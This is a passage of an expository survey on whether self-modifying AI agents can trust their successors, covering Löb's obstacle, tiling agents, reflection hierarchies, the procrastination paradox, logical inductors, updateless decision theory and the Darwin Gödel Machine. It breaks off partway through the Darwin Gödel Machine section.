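A student who expects to drop out of an evening course may decide not to buy the textbook, then fall behind and drop out. If the same student had expected to finish, they might have bought the book and finished. Whichever prediction the student believes comes true, so its accuracy doesn't show that it was the better one to believe.

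The choice between options A and B has the same structure. The agent can consistently be certain that it will take A or certain that it will take B. If it is certain that it will take A, G has a probability of 0.1 given A, so A is worth 9 and the agent takes it. The reflection principle allows both sets of beliefs, although the agent loses 4 on average under one of them.

In games, too, consistency doesn't exclude bad outcomes, since one equilibrium can be worse for every player than another. A participant in the 2013 discussion expected that, for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some beliefs that satisfy the reflection principle would make the players play it, but hadn't checked the proof. Fallenstein and colleagues later proved the corresponding result for reflective oracles.

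Sometimes another party can choose among the consistent predictions. Suppose a reliable predictor tells the agent which bill it will take. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the predictor can then control the agent by choosing what to announce, but that the agent's pattern of responses determines which announcements can come true. The table shows four possible patterns.

| How the agent responds | Announcements that would come true |
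|---|---|
| Takes the bill that the predictor announces | "five" and "ten" |
| Takes the ten in any case | "ten" |
| Takes the five in any case | "five" |
| Takes the bill that the predictor doesn't announce | none |

With the first pattern, the predictor decides which bill the agent gets. With the second, the only correct announcement is the one that is best for the agent. With the last, the predictor can't make a correct announcement, just as Predict can't be right about the program Q.

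The agent therefore does best if it settles on a pattern before it hears the prediction. Updateless decision theory generalizes this into a rule that an agent should do whatever its earlier self would have committed to. But the earlier self has to foresee every situation that might arise, and an agent that is still learning will meet possibilities it hadn't thought of.

An agent that gets its predictions from an oracle also has to find the consistent solutions before it can compare them. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that at least one exists but doesn't show which is best. The search that approaches a limit-computable oracle tests its tables only for consistency, so the order in which it tries them can determine whether the agent gets the five or the ten.

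## Can an agent trust a successor by proof?

An agent usually can't predict what a more capable successor will do, but it may still be able to approve the successor's decision rule. Suppose the agent acts only when it can prove that the act is good, and the successor would follow the same rule. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem prevents it from proving this about its own theory.

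### An agent that acts only on proof

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent with three parts:

- The fallback is a default act for every situation, such as doing nothing.
- The suggester is a clever program that nobody fully trusts. It proposes an act, together with a proof in some theory T that the act's expected payoff is at least as high as the fallback's.
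- The verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed act. Otherwise, it uses the fallback.

Anyone who believes T's theorems can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback, however unreliable the suggester is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had studied similar agents in a 2013 draft. They called these tiling agents because each one approves another very like itself, as in a repeating pattern of tiles.

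Now suppose the proposed act is to replace the agent with a new version. The new version has its own suggester, verifier and fallback, and it checks proofs in a theory T′. To approve the replacement, the old version needs the following argument in T:

1. If the new version always used its own fallback, the result would be at least as good as the old fallback. This is an assumption about the environment.
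2. The new version departs from its fallback only for acts that T′ proves to be at least as good. The old version can prove this from the new version's code.
3. Whatever T′ proves about such acts is true.
4. The new version does at least as well as its own fallback. From lines 2 and 3.
5. The replacement is at least as good as the old fallback. From lines 1 and 4.

The old version needs line 3 because it doesn't know which acts the new version will consider. If it knew, it could check each act itself, but then it would be doing the new version's reasoning.

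### The Löbian obstacle

If T′ is the same theory as T, line 3 requires T to prove, for every act x, "if T proves that x is at least as good as the new fallback, then it is". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it proves that x is at least as good as the fallback. T would then have to prove that no available act is worse than the fallback. In any realistic case that is false, so a sound theory can't prove it. So the agent can't use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself on a faster computer.

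We could add line 3 as an axiom, since the diagonal lemma allows a theory to have axioms about itself. Löb's theorem would also apply to the enlarged theory, which would then prove that every act, even a disastrous one, is at least as good as the fallback.

A circular standard has the same result. Suppose an act passes if it is safe, or if T proves that it passes. Under this standard, T can prove "if T proves that the act passes, then it passes". By Löb's theorem, T then proves that every act passes, including acts it cannot prove safe.

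Fallenstein and Soares found the same problem in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that doing so is better than staying the same. The machine can't prove that a new version with the same theory is reliable. It also has trouble proving that any change is a strict improvement, because it can't rule out that its theory is inconsistent. If the theory is inconsistent, the machine's present verifier might accept an invalid argument for the best possible act.

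### A ladder of theories

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axioms "if T₀ proves A, then A". Let T₂ be T₁ plus the same axioms about T₁, and so on. Each theory can prove that the one below it is sound, meaning that everything the lower theory proves is true.

An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't approve another successor by this argument. Starting with a higher number only delays this. An agent that started at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ and rewrote itself once a second would reach T₀ in less than twelve days.

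Starting at an infinite level doesn't help either. A theory that includes all of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on can prove each of them sound, but the first successor has to use a particular one, perhaps number one billion, and only finitely many levels remain below it. A chain of successors that starts at a higher infinite level also ends, because every descending sequence of ordinals (the numbers that extend counting beyond the finite) comes to an end.

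The successors also become less capable. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching tree, the hydra, which grows new branches after each cut. Every strategy eventually destroys every hydra. Peano arithmetic can prove this for any particular height of hydra but not for all heights at once. The theory one level above Peano arithmetic can prove it for all heights, because it can rely on those separate proofs being right. So a parent using the stronger theory might solve a problem that a successor using Peano arithmetic can't.

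### A ladder that never reaches the bottom

The numbering could also go up instead of down, with T₀ trusting T₁, T₁ trusting T₂, and so on forever. AI researchers call this a waterfall. Its definition is circular, because T₀'s axioms refer to T₁, whose axioms refer to T₂. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* reports a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one series of theories fits such a definition.

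The plain version is inconsistent. All the theories have the same form, so raising every index by one turns a proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁. T₀ can prove this, so it can prove that if T₀ were inconsistent, T₁ would be too. Since T₀ also proves that T₁ is consistent, it proves its own consistency, which no consistent theory of this kind can do. *Waterfall Truth Predicates* derives the same series from an upside-down version of Tarski's hierarchy, in which each truth predicate covers sentences that contain higher-numbered truth predicates.

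Herreshoff found a way to repair the waterfall. Each Tₙ consists of Peano arithmetic and the axioms

ψ(n) → (if Tₙ₊₁ proves A, then A),

where ψ(n) is the sentence "n is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC". If ZFC is consistent, Tₙ can confirm ψ(n) for its own n by calculation, and so it trusts Tₙ₊₁. But it can't prove ψ(n) for all n at once, because that would amount to proving ZFC consistent. It therefore can't shift its own proofs up a level. Every theory in the series includes Peano arithmetic, so no successor is weaker than that.

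However, these theories prove something false. If ψ(n) held for every n, T₀ could shift its proofs after all, and would be inconsistent. T₀ can prove this, so it also proves that ψ(n) fails for some n, which means that ZFC is inconsistent. In 1988, the logician Albert Visser built a similar series, which *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) reconstructs. Each of Visser's theories also proves that the next one is sound, one formula at a time, and they too are consistent but have false theorems.

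### The button that every agent leaves to its successor

A different choice of ψ wouldn't have helped. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. Each day it can press the button or do nothing, in which case it faces the same choice the next day. It reasons that if it does nothing, then tomorrow it will either press the button or have proved that the button will be pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent concludes that it can do nothing today. It reasons this way every day and never presses the button. This is called the procrastination paradox.

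The same story proves a general theorem. Suppose there is an infinite, computable sequence of theories Tₙ, each of which includes Peano arithmetic and proves that the next is sound. Agent n uses Tₙ and presses the button on day n unless Tₙ proves that it will be pressed after day n. For simplicity, we ignore how long the agent takes to find out whether such a proof exists. The first five steps of the proof take place inside Tₙ.

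1. Agent n + 1 either presses the button or doesn't.
2. If it does, there is a press after day n.
3. If it doesn't, Tₙ₊₁ proves that there will be a press after day n + 1.
4. In that case there will be such a press, because Tₙ₊₁ is sound.
5. Either way, there is a press after day n.
6. Tₙ has now proved line 5, so agent n doesn't press the button.

This holds for every n, so nobody ever presses the button, and every theory in the series has proved a false sentence.

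The theories may still be consistent, as Herreshoff's are, but then they can be true only in nonstandard models, where somebody presses the button on a day whose number is larger than every ordinary whole number.

An agent that reasons in ZFC every day can't take step 4, because ZFC doesn't prove its own soundness, so it presses the button on the first day. Fallenstein and Soares say that the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and warn that removing the obstacle could easily bring the paradox back.

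### Trust for goals of the form "never"

The theorem leaves room for weaker kinds of trust. At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Christiano and Fallenstein kept Herreshoff's ψ(n) but replaced the claim that the next theory is sound with the claim that it is consistent:

Tₙ is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom ψ(n) → "Tₙ₊₁ is consistent".

In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein shows that if ZFC is consistent, every theory in the sequence is sound. Fallenstein starts the proof by supposing, within ZFC, that ZFC is inconsistent.

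1. Let n be the smallest code number of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Then ψ(n) is false, so the extra axiom of Tₙ has no effect, and Tₙ is equivalent to Peano arithmetic.
2. Tₙ₋₁ is then Peano arithmetic plus the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, Tₙ₋₂ adds the consistency of that theory, and so on down to T₀. ZFC can prove that all of these are consistent.
3. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent", or equivalently, "if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent".
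4. If T₀ really were inconsistent, ZFC could confirm this by calculation. It would then prove its own consistency, so it would be inconsistent.

T₀ is therefore consistent if ZFC is. Since T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent, T₁ is consistent too, and the same reasoning applies to each later theory in the series. The extra axioms are then all true, which makes the theories sound.

For some goals, an agent only needs to know that its successor's theory is consistent. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proves the Π₁ sentence "this program never deletes the backup". If the sentence were false, the program would delete the backup at some step, and Tₙ₊₁ could prove that by tracing the program up to that step, which would contradict its first proof. So if Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, the sentence is true, and Tₙ can formalize this argument. Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world".

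Agents with such goals can keep handing over to successors forever. Each theory is slightly weaker than the one before, but the decline must stop at some point if strength is measured in the usual way, by an ordinal. This kind of trust also doesn't allow an agent to leave pressing the button to its successor, because "Somebody will press it" isn't a Π₁ sentence.

### How much trust an endless series allows

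Long before AI researchers studied such series, the logicians Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay showed that there is a computable series of sound theories in which each proves the next consistent. They also showed that Peano arithmetic can't prove of any such series that every theory in it proves the next one consistent. Each handover may therefore be provably fine even though Peano arithmetic can't confirm in advance that all of them will be.

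Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) show in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* that there is an infinite computable sequence of theories in which no theory proves a false Σ₁ sentence and each proves this about the next, but that no such sequence exists for Σ₂ sentences.

In the button example, if the agents can search for proofs without limit, "somebody will press the button" means that there is a day on which no proof of a later press exists. This is a Σ₂ sentence, so the theorem about the button rules out trust at this level. But if each agent has a fixed time limit for its search, a program can check what happens on any given day, and the sentence is Σ₁. With the series for Σ₁ sentences, T₀ still proves that somebody will press the button. The Σ₁ sentences T₀ proves are true, so at some point an agent runs out of time before it finds a proof, and presses.

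*On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) raised the question of whether a series for Σ₂ sentences could exist if it only had to be limit-computable. Łełyk and Walsh show that the answer depends on how each theory refers to the next. Such a series exists if each theory refers to the next by a description of its axioms. If it uses the code of a program that lists the axioms instead, no such series exists, at least if each theory can prove that there is a next one. The second case is closer to that of an AI system, which has to write its successor as a program.

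### An unknown number of steps

In all these series, the agent has to switch to a new theory each time it approves a successor. Parametric polymorphism, a construction of Fallenstein's that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff included in their draft, lets parent and child use the same theory. It adds a symbol k to a theory T. The symbol stands for some whole number, but T has no information about which. The new axioms are

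if k > 0 and T proves A(k), then A(k − 1).

T remains consistent because its axioms are true for every value of k. When k is 0, they have no effect. If they are true when k is 5, everything T proves is also true when k is 5. When k is 6, the axioms mean only that what T proves holds for k − 1, which is 5, so they are true for 6 too. The same argument works from any number to the next.

Suppose that on day 0 the parent wants to be sure nothing will go wrong through day k. On day 1, the child will act only if T proves that nothing will go wrong through day 1 + k. The axioms let the parent replace k with k − 1, so it concludes that nothing will go wrong through day 1 + (k − 1), which is day k. If k is 0, the parent only has to check day 0. The parent can therefore approve an exact copy of itself. Since k can be any number, we can see from outside that the chain is safe for any number of days.

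This trust depends on the child acting later than the parent. *Vingean Reflection*, a summary of a later MIRI workshop, illustrates the limit with an agent that faces a hard decision and sees that a copy of itself, in the same situation, has already made it. The agent knows that the copy acts only on proof, so it would like to save time by copying its choice. But the copy proved the act safe up to day k, and the axioms let the agent conclude only that the act is safe up to day k − 1.

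A commenter on the post argued that agents shouldn't imitate so readily. If someone told such an agent that it was about to take a certain action, it could reason that it takes only safe actions, conclude that this one was safe, and take it, whatever the action was. The post now specifies that the copy must have made its own decision instead of imitating another copy.

Parametric polymorphism lets an agent keep running without changing its code. Most proof-based agents with a strict safety requirement would rather destroy themselves than keep running, because they can't prove that they will be safe in the future. The agents in a waterfall avoid this only by rewriting themselves every time they examine their own code. The drawback of parametric polymorphism is that the agent's beliefs are about a number k that corresponds to nothing it knows of in the world.

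Some ignorance of this kind may be unavoidable. *Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) shows that a theory that asserts its own truth and specifies a program that lists its theorems is untrue, given some mild further axioms. The paper also constructs true theories that only just avoid this combination. An agent that can read its own source code would find it hard to give up specifying such a program.

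### Weaker arithmetic

The logician Dan Willard constructed theories that can prove their own consistency because their arithmetic is too weak for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem to apply. They replace addition and multiplication with operations that never produce a number larger than their inputs, such as subtraction and division. They can still express "x + y = z", roughly as "z − x = y", but the weakest of them can't prove that every number has a next number.

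This undermines the derivability conditions. Combining a proof of "if A, then B" with a proof of A produces a longer proof, which has a larger code number. A theory that can't prove that larger numbers always exist can't prove that the combined proof exists. Some of Willard's theories do assume that any two numbers have a sum, but they prove their consistency only for semantic tableaux, a restricted method of proof that has no rule for combining proofs in this way.

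Some of Willard's theories can prove every Π₁ theorem of Peano arithmetic in translated form. An agent that used one of his theories could show that an exact copy of itself will never prove a contradiction. However, it also needs to conclude from this that what the copy proves safe is safe. In Fallenstein's series, that step turned a counterexample into a proof, which again requires a larger number, so Willard's theories can't in general support it. An agent that used the weakest of them couldn't prove that every day has a next day, which would make long-term planning hard.

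### Consistency one proof at a time

The logician Sergei Artemov argues that Gödel's second theorem doesn't rule out proving Peano arithmetic's consistency within Peano arithmetic. The theorem is about a single sentence, "no number is the code of a proof of a contradiction". Artemov holds that consistency is better understood as a scheme of separate claims, one for each derivation, that the derivation doesn't end in a contradiction.

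He describes a procedure that takes any derivation in Peano arithmetic and constructs a proof that the derivation contains no contradiction. The procedure finds the most complex formula in the derivation, then uses arithmetic's definition of truth for formulas up to that complexity to show that every line is true. Peano arithmetic can prove that the procedure always works.

Artemov's result is mathematically sound, and whether it counts as a proof of consistency is a matter of definition. But it doesn't give a parent agent what it needs. The procedure needs a derivation to work on, and the parent has to decide whether to trust its successor before the successor has produced any. The parent needs to know that no derivation ends in a contradiction. Artemov's result shows that, for every derivation, Peano arithmetic proves that it doesn't end in a contradiction. Drawing the parent's conclusion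 from this result requires the kind of trust that Löb's theorem rules out.

*Vingean Reflection* illustrates this with the notebook problem, in which an agent that has run out of memory writes its theorems in a notebook. A week later, it finds a theorem there without the proof. It can conclude that it proved the theorem, but not that the theorem is true. If the notebook also contained the proof, the agent could check it line by line, but it may not have room to store its proofs, and checking them takes time.

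### Probabilities and oracles

The outer reflection principle and reflective oracles avoid Tarski's and Turing's contradictions, but that may not be enough to get the button pressed. Fallenstein and Soares report that the probabilistic system from 2013 fails in almost the same way as proof-based agents.

Let bₙ be the probability that somebody presses the button on day n or later, and let agent n press it only if bₙ₊₁ is below 1.

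1. Suppose that bₙ is below 1 for some n.
2. Any press on day n + 1 or later is also a press on day n or later. So bₙ₊₁ is at most bₙ, and is below 1 too.
3. By the outer reflection principle, the system is certain that bₙ₊₁ is below 1. It is therefore certain that agent n presses the button.
4. So bₙ is 1, which contradicts line 1.

Every bₙ must therefore be 1. An agent presses only if the next probability is below 1, so no agent presses, even though the system still assigns probability 1 to some agent pressing. As with the sentence Z, the system avoids a contradiction because its symbol for one of its own probabilities can stand for a number infinitesimally below 1.

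Suppose the agents have a reflective oracle, and let Bₙ be a program that searches from day n onward for a button press and outputs 1 if it finds one. Agent n queries the oracle about Bₙ₊₁ with threshold 1 and presses the button if the answer is no. If the cutoff for Bₙ₊₁ is below 1, the oracle must answer no, so the agent presses. An argument like the one above then shows that every cutoff must be 1. At a cutoff of 1, the oracle may answer either way, so it can consistently answer yes every day. Then no agent presses and every search runs forever, so nothing contradicts the oracle's prediction that the searches succeed.

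### Deadlines and discounting

A deadline solves the problem. If somebody has to press the button by day 30, the agent on day 30 can't leave it to a successor, so it presses the button, and earlier agents can rely on this. The thirty agents hand over only 29 times, so a finite ladder from T₂₉ to T₀ is long enough. This works only if the agents know the deadline, or at least an upper limit on it, when they choose the first theory.

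Discounting makes later rewards count for less, which removes the indifference between pressing the button now and pressing it later that caused the problem. Suppose pressing it is worth 1 today, 0.9 tomorrow and 0.81 the day after. An agent that leaves the button to its successor gets at most 0.9, so it can't prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing now.

Fallenstein and Soares show that discounting also makes an endless series of theories useful for a wider range of goals. "This plan is at least as good as the fallback" is normally a claim about an infinite sum of rewards. If the rewards and discounts are computable fractions, the agent can instead say that, for all j and k, the plan's rewards through period j, plus the most that could still follow, are at least as large as the fallback's rewards through period k. A program can check this for any j and k, so the claim is a Π₁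 sentence, and an agent that uses Tₙ can trust a successor that proves it in Tₙ₊₁.

However, an agent that discounts cares little about the distant future. With a discount of 1% a year, a catastrophe a thousand years from now counts for less than 1/20,000 as much as one today. Someone who wants humanity to survive indefinitely may not want to give an AI system a goal that discounts the future.

The importance of the case without discounting is debatable. Real agents may never face an infinite series of chances to delay, and many sensible methods of reasoning break down in infinite problems. But a person sees at once that somebody has to press the button. If a formal agent with unlimited time misses this, the formal theory has left out something about how people reason.

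### Is this too much to ask of trust?

One objection is that the obstacle comes from an unreasonably strict definition of trust, since people trust their later selves without proving that their own reasoning is sound. Commenters on Yudkowsky's announcement of the 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, pointed out that Löb's theorem has little bearing on humans, and that even a calculator modifies itself in that its memory changes.

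Yudkowsky wants proofs because small risks add up. If each change to an AI system has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, a million changes have a 63% chance of causing at least one. Testing on samples leaves some risk of this kind with each change. A proof is as reliable as its axioms, so if those are true, a thousand proved changes are as safe as one. People rarely rewrite their own minds, so they haven't needed this level of reliability.

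An agent can't solve the problem just by trusting its theory about only one thing, such as whether a particular act is safe. Löb's theorem applies to single sentences, so the problem remains if parent and child use the same theory in the same way. This answers a narrower version of the objection, which accepts that the agent needs proofs but questions whether it has to show that its theory is sound. Christiano and Fallenstein's series also changes the theory, and parametric polymorphism changes the period the proof covers.

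The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested a looser rule for action. The agent would act if it could prove that an act is safe, or prove that this is provable, or prove that it is provable that it is provable, and so on. An outsider who trusts the theory has no reason to object, because all of these imply that the act is safe. The rule solves the notebook problem, since an extra "it is provable that" no longer matters. But it doesn't remove the original obstacle, because a parent knows only that its successor will have a proof with some number of these layers. The parent can't prove in advance what that number will be, and its own rule requires a specific number.

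The parent could also keep the proof checker fixed. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that progress in verification and language models makes it worth revisiting self-modifying programs, provided that every modification carries a proof. If each modification provably preserves some property, the people who run the system can conclude that the property will always hold, because they trust the checker. The system never has to prove that the checker's theory is sound. This avoids the Löbian obstacle as long as nobody wants the system to replace its checker. Fallenstein and Soares considered a more ambitious case, in which an AI system may want to adopt a completely different design, such as one spread over many computers.

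Yudkowsky agreed that a realistic AI would work very differently from the agents in the draft. He compared the work to describing how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. That description is far from a working chess program, but someone who couldn't give it would be confused about the game. He also argued that a formal model at least lets people see exactly where it fails. For example, he said, the division of labour between suggester and verifier fails for agents that reason with probabilities, because new evidence can overturn a probable conclusion but not a proof. One critic still doubted that research on any single model of future AI was likely to matter, since there may be ten billion equally plausible ones.

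## Can an agent trust a successor without proof?

People rely on their later judgment without proving that it is sound. Someone who will read a surveyor's report tomorrow will wait until then to decide whether to buy the house, because they expect to be better informed. On this view, an agent can trust a successor if it has good reason to expect the successor's beliefs to be more accurate than its own. This requires much less than proving that everything the successor proves is true, which the agent cannot do because of Löb's theorem. But the expectation can be wrong, and an agent that rewrites itself thousands of times takes that risk each time.

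### Treating a later self as an expert

Van Fraassen's principle about later probabilities, which dates from 1984, makes this idea exact. With P₀ for your probabilities now and P₁ for your later ones, it requires

P₀(A, given that P₁(A) = r) = r.

Philosophers call this principle Reflection. It differs from the reflection principle of 2013, which is about a system's present probabilities.

Your probability for A should therefore equal the average of the probabilities you might have later, weighted by how likely you think each is. If the surveyor's report is equally likely to leave you 90% or 30% confident that the house is sound, you should be 60% confident today.

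Van Fraassen defended the principle with a betting argument, which Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sets out in detail. Suppose you think there is an even chance that you will be 90% confident tomorrow, but that even then the house would have only a 50% chance of being sound. A bookmaker can offer you three deals, each of which looks fair to you when you accept it:

1. Today, you sell the bookmaker a ticket for 50 cents. It pays a dollar if the house is sound. You both agree to cancel the sale if you aren't 90% confident tomorrow.
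2. Today, you bet 20 cents at even odds that you will be 90% confident tomorrow.
3. Tomorrow, if you are 90% confident, you buy the ticket back for 90 cents.

You lose 20 cents either way. If you are 90% confident tomorrow, you lose 40 cents on the ticket and win 20 cents on the bet. If you aren't, you lose 20 cents on the bet.

### Errors an agent can foresee

The usual objection to the principle is that people can sometimes foresee that they will be wrong. In 1991, the philosopher David Christensen imagined a drug that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone about to take it knows they will soon be 99% confident, so under the principle they should be 99% confident already. In William Talbott's example, you are eating spaghetti, and you know that you will later forget this meal and remember only that you have spaghetti on one night in ten. Under the principle,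 you should be only 10% confident that you are eating spaghetti now.

Briggs keeps the principle for people who are certain that they will respond correctly to true evidence. Everyone else should correct for the error they expect:

P₀(A, given that P₁(A) = r) = r − D,

where D is how overconfident you expect to be if your later probability is r. Suppose you are 90% sure that a friend, who is a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. You also know that he will convince you completely of whatever he tells you. If he reports heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 5% chance that he guessed correctly. You will be 100% confident when you should be 95% confident, so D is 5 percentage points.

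The sure loss in the betting argument remains. Someone who expects to take the drug can foresee that they will accept bad bets. Briggs calls this self-doubt and distinguishes it from inconsistency, because the person's present beliefs are consistent with one another. An agent about to hand over to a successor may need this kind of doubt.

The corrected formula follows from the ordinary rules of probability, so it holds for good and bad successors alike. The agent still has to work out how large D is. Briggs's account assumes that beliefs change only in response to new evidence, but an agent with limited computing power also changes its mind by thinking for longer.

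### How a logical inductor trusts its later prices

Logical inductors, the market-based reasoners, revise their beliefs in this way and still satisfy a version of van Fraassen's principle. Suppose an efficient program can write down a list of sentences, and each day n is paired with a later day, such as day 2n. A logical inductor learns to set its day-n price for the nth sentence close to the price it expects on the later day, because if it expected the price to rise, it would already have raised it.

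The self-trust theorem concerns what the inductor believes now, supposing that its later price will be high. Let φ be today's sentence, and choose a threshold of 95 cents and a margin of 1 cent. The theorem gives each possible later price a weight w:

- w is 0 if the later price is 95 cents or less;
- w rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the later price goes from 95 to 96 cents;
- w is 1 if the later price is 96 cents or more.

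Write E for the inductor's expectations today. The theorem states that, with an error that shrinks to zero over time,

E(w if φ is true, and 0 otherwise) ≥ 0.95 × E(w).

Suppose the inductor assigns a 20% probability to the later price being above 96 cents and an 80% probability to it being below 95 cents. Then E(w) is 0.2, and the left-hand side must be at least 0.19. Dividing by 0.2 shows that the inductor's probability for φ, given a later price above 96 cents, is at least 95%. This holds even if today's price is only 30 cents.

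A trader enforces this in much the same way as the bookmaker did. If today's market undervalued the bet on φ in cases where the later price will be high, the trader could buy that bet now and sell it on the later day for more than 95 cents per share.

The gradual weight is necessary because of diagonal sentences. Let φ be the sentence "the later price of φ will be below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, φ is false, and the inductor's current prices reflect this. A rule with a sharp threshold would wrongly require the inductor to assign φ a probability of at least 50% in that case. Suppose instead that the weight rises from 0 at 50 cents to 1 at 51 cents. The later price of φ will be extremely close to 50 cents, perhaps 50.001 cents, which gets a weight of only 0.001. Both sides of the inequality are then almost zero, so it can hold. The inductor can therefore trust its later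 self in general while treating φ as an exception.

A logical inductor can also learn to trust a logic stronger than its own, which a proof-based agent can't do. Suppose it learns from the theorems of Peano arithmetic and its successor will use ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, the inductor learns to expect that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction within any length a program can calculate, just as it does for Peano arithmetic. It also learns to distrust inconsistent theories, even those whose shortest contradictions are far too long to find, if an efficient program can list the theories. A program that assumed every theory was consistent until it found a contradiction would trust ZFC too, but it would also trust those inconsistent theories.

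The self-trust theorem leaves out much of what an agent wants from a successor. It guarantees nothing for any particular day, and it covers patterns of questions rather than one-off decisions. It applies only to the same algorithm running for longer, so it doesn't help with a successor that has a new design or a damaged memory. It also covers only beliefs, so a successor could have accurate beliefs about where the button is and still leave it for someone else to press.

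### Why Löb's proof fails for probabilities

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) extends the idea from beliefs to decisions. It starts from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning.

Löb's theorem has a direct counterpart for likely sentences, meaning those the reasoner gives a probability of at least 99%, but the counterpart is false. It would be that if the reasoner proves "if A is likely, then A", it also proves A. The sentence 0 = 1 is a counterexample. Suppose the reasoner can prove that it is nearly certain of 0 ≠ 1, and that its probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to 1. Then it can prove that 0 = 1 is not likely. It can therefore prove "if 0 = 1 is likely, then 0 = 1", because the condition is false, but it doesn't prove 0 = 1. Peano arithmetic, by contrast, can't prove "if 0 = 1 is provable,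 then 0 = 1", by Gödel's second theorem.

Löb's proof fails at the step from "S is provable" to "it is provable that S is provable". Under the 2013 reflection principle, a system that gives S a probability of 99% can be certain that this probability is above 98.9999%, but not that it is at least 99%. The proof needs these two thresholds to be equal. If they could be, the proof would work, which fits the finding by Cieśliński and colleagues that an agent can't have "if I am certain, I am certain that I am certain" as an axiom.

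This removes an obstacle to self-trust, but it doesn't show that any particular agent will or should trust its successor. In the button problem, the 2013 system trusted its later selves too much.

### Agents that have no reason to change themselves

By Demski and colleagues' definition, one agent trusts another if, given the chance to modify the other, it doesn't prefer to. A property of an agent tiles if earlier versions of the agent trust later ones, so that the property lasts.

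Many decision rules fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for 10 dollars. On tails, it gives you 100 dollars if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth 45 dollars on average, but once the coin lands heads, paying only loses you 10 dollars. An agent that decides based on its latest information would refuse to pay, so before the toss it has a reason to rewrite itself into an agent that pays.

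Updateless decision theory (UDT) avoids this conflict by judging every act from the agent's original point of view. Wei Dai proposed two versions. In UDT 1.0, the agent chooses a response only to the observation it faces, and is uncertain about what it would do in other situations. In UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a policy, with a response to every possible observation, in a single step.

The proof of trust for UDT 1.1 assumes that payoffs depend only on an agent's outward behaviour, not on how it thinks. Any policy that involves self-modification then produces the same behaviour as some policy without it, so self-modification is never strictly better. But a UDT 1.1 agent makes every decision in advance, so it never has to trust a later self that knows more.

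UDT 1.0 leaves decisions to its later self, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is more than two thirds confident that its other choice is red, it also chooses red. One of the theorems in *Understanding Trust* assumes that such coordination failures don't occur. Demski and colleagues find this assumption unsatisfying, because the agent then trusts its own decisions largely by assumption.

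Their main theorem has the agent reason about how it will decide. Imagine a robot that could solder one of its circuits tonight to make sure that it takes the bridge tomorrow. The argument against soldering goes as follows:

1. Soldering the circuit is worth the same as pretending to solder it and then taking the bridge anyway. This is a fairness assumption.
2. So soldering is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary act tonight and a particular route tomorrow.
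3. The robot expects that leaving the route to the rule that finds this best combination will be worth at least as much as naming the route now. Demski and colleagues call this assumption faith in joint argmax.
4. The robot is certain that it will choose tomorrow's route by its usual rule. It also assumes that this rule will pick the route from the best combination.
5. So soldering is worth no more than the best ordinary act tonight, with the route left open.

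The robot doesn't need to know which route it will take. But the theorem covers only modifications that fix a single later decision and don't trigger further modifications.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which requires the robot to know the value of tomorrow's choice, or overestimate it, without knowing what the choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. If a successor is much more capable, the value of its choices is a large part of what the agent wanted to find out. The agent also relies on its own probabilities, so its trust can be misplaced. Because the theorem shows only that self-modification is never strictly better, an indifferent agent might still modify itself.

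The proof is presented as a sketch, and it has other gaps. The agent has to form expectations about its own expectations. The 2013 reflection principle might make this consistent, but no program can compute the probabilities it requires. Logical induction is computable, but an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest prices can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues conjecture that extra conditions on the prices would solve this, but they have not yet proved it.

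### Testing a successor

Engineers who build self-modifying systems usually test the new version instead. In 2025, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires with scores on programming benchmarks. Their system begins with one coding agent, a program that uses a fixed language model to edit and run code. It then repeats the following steps:

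1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to make it.
3. The system tests the resulting agent and adds it to the archive if it still works and can still edit code, even if its score has fallen.

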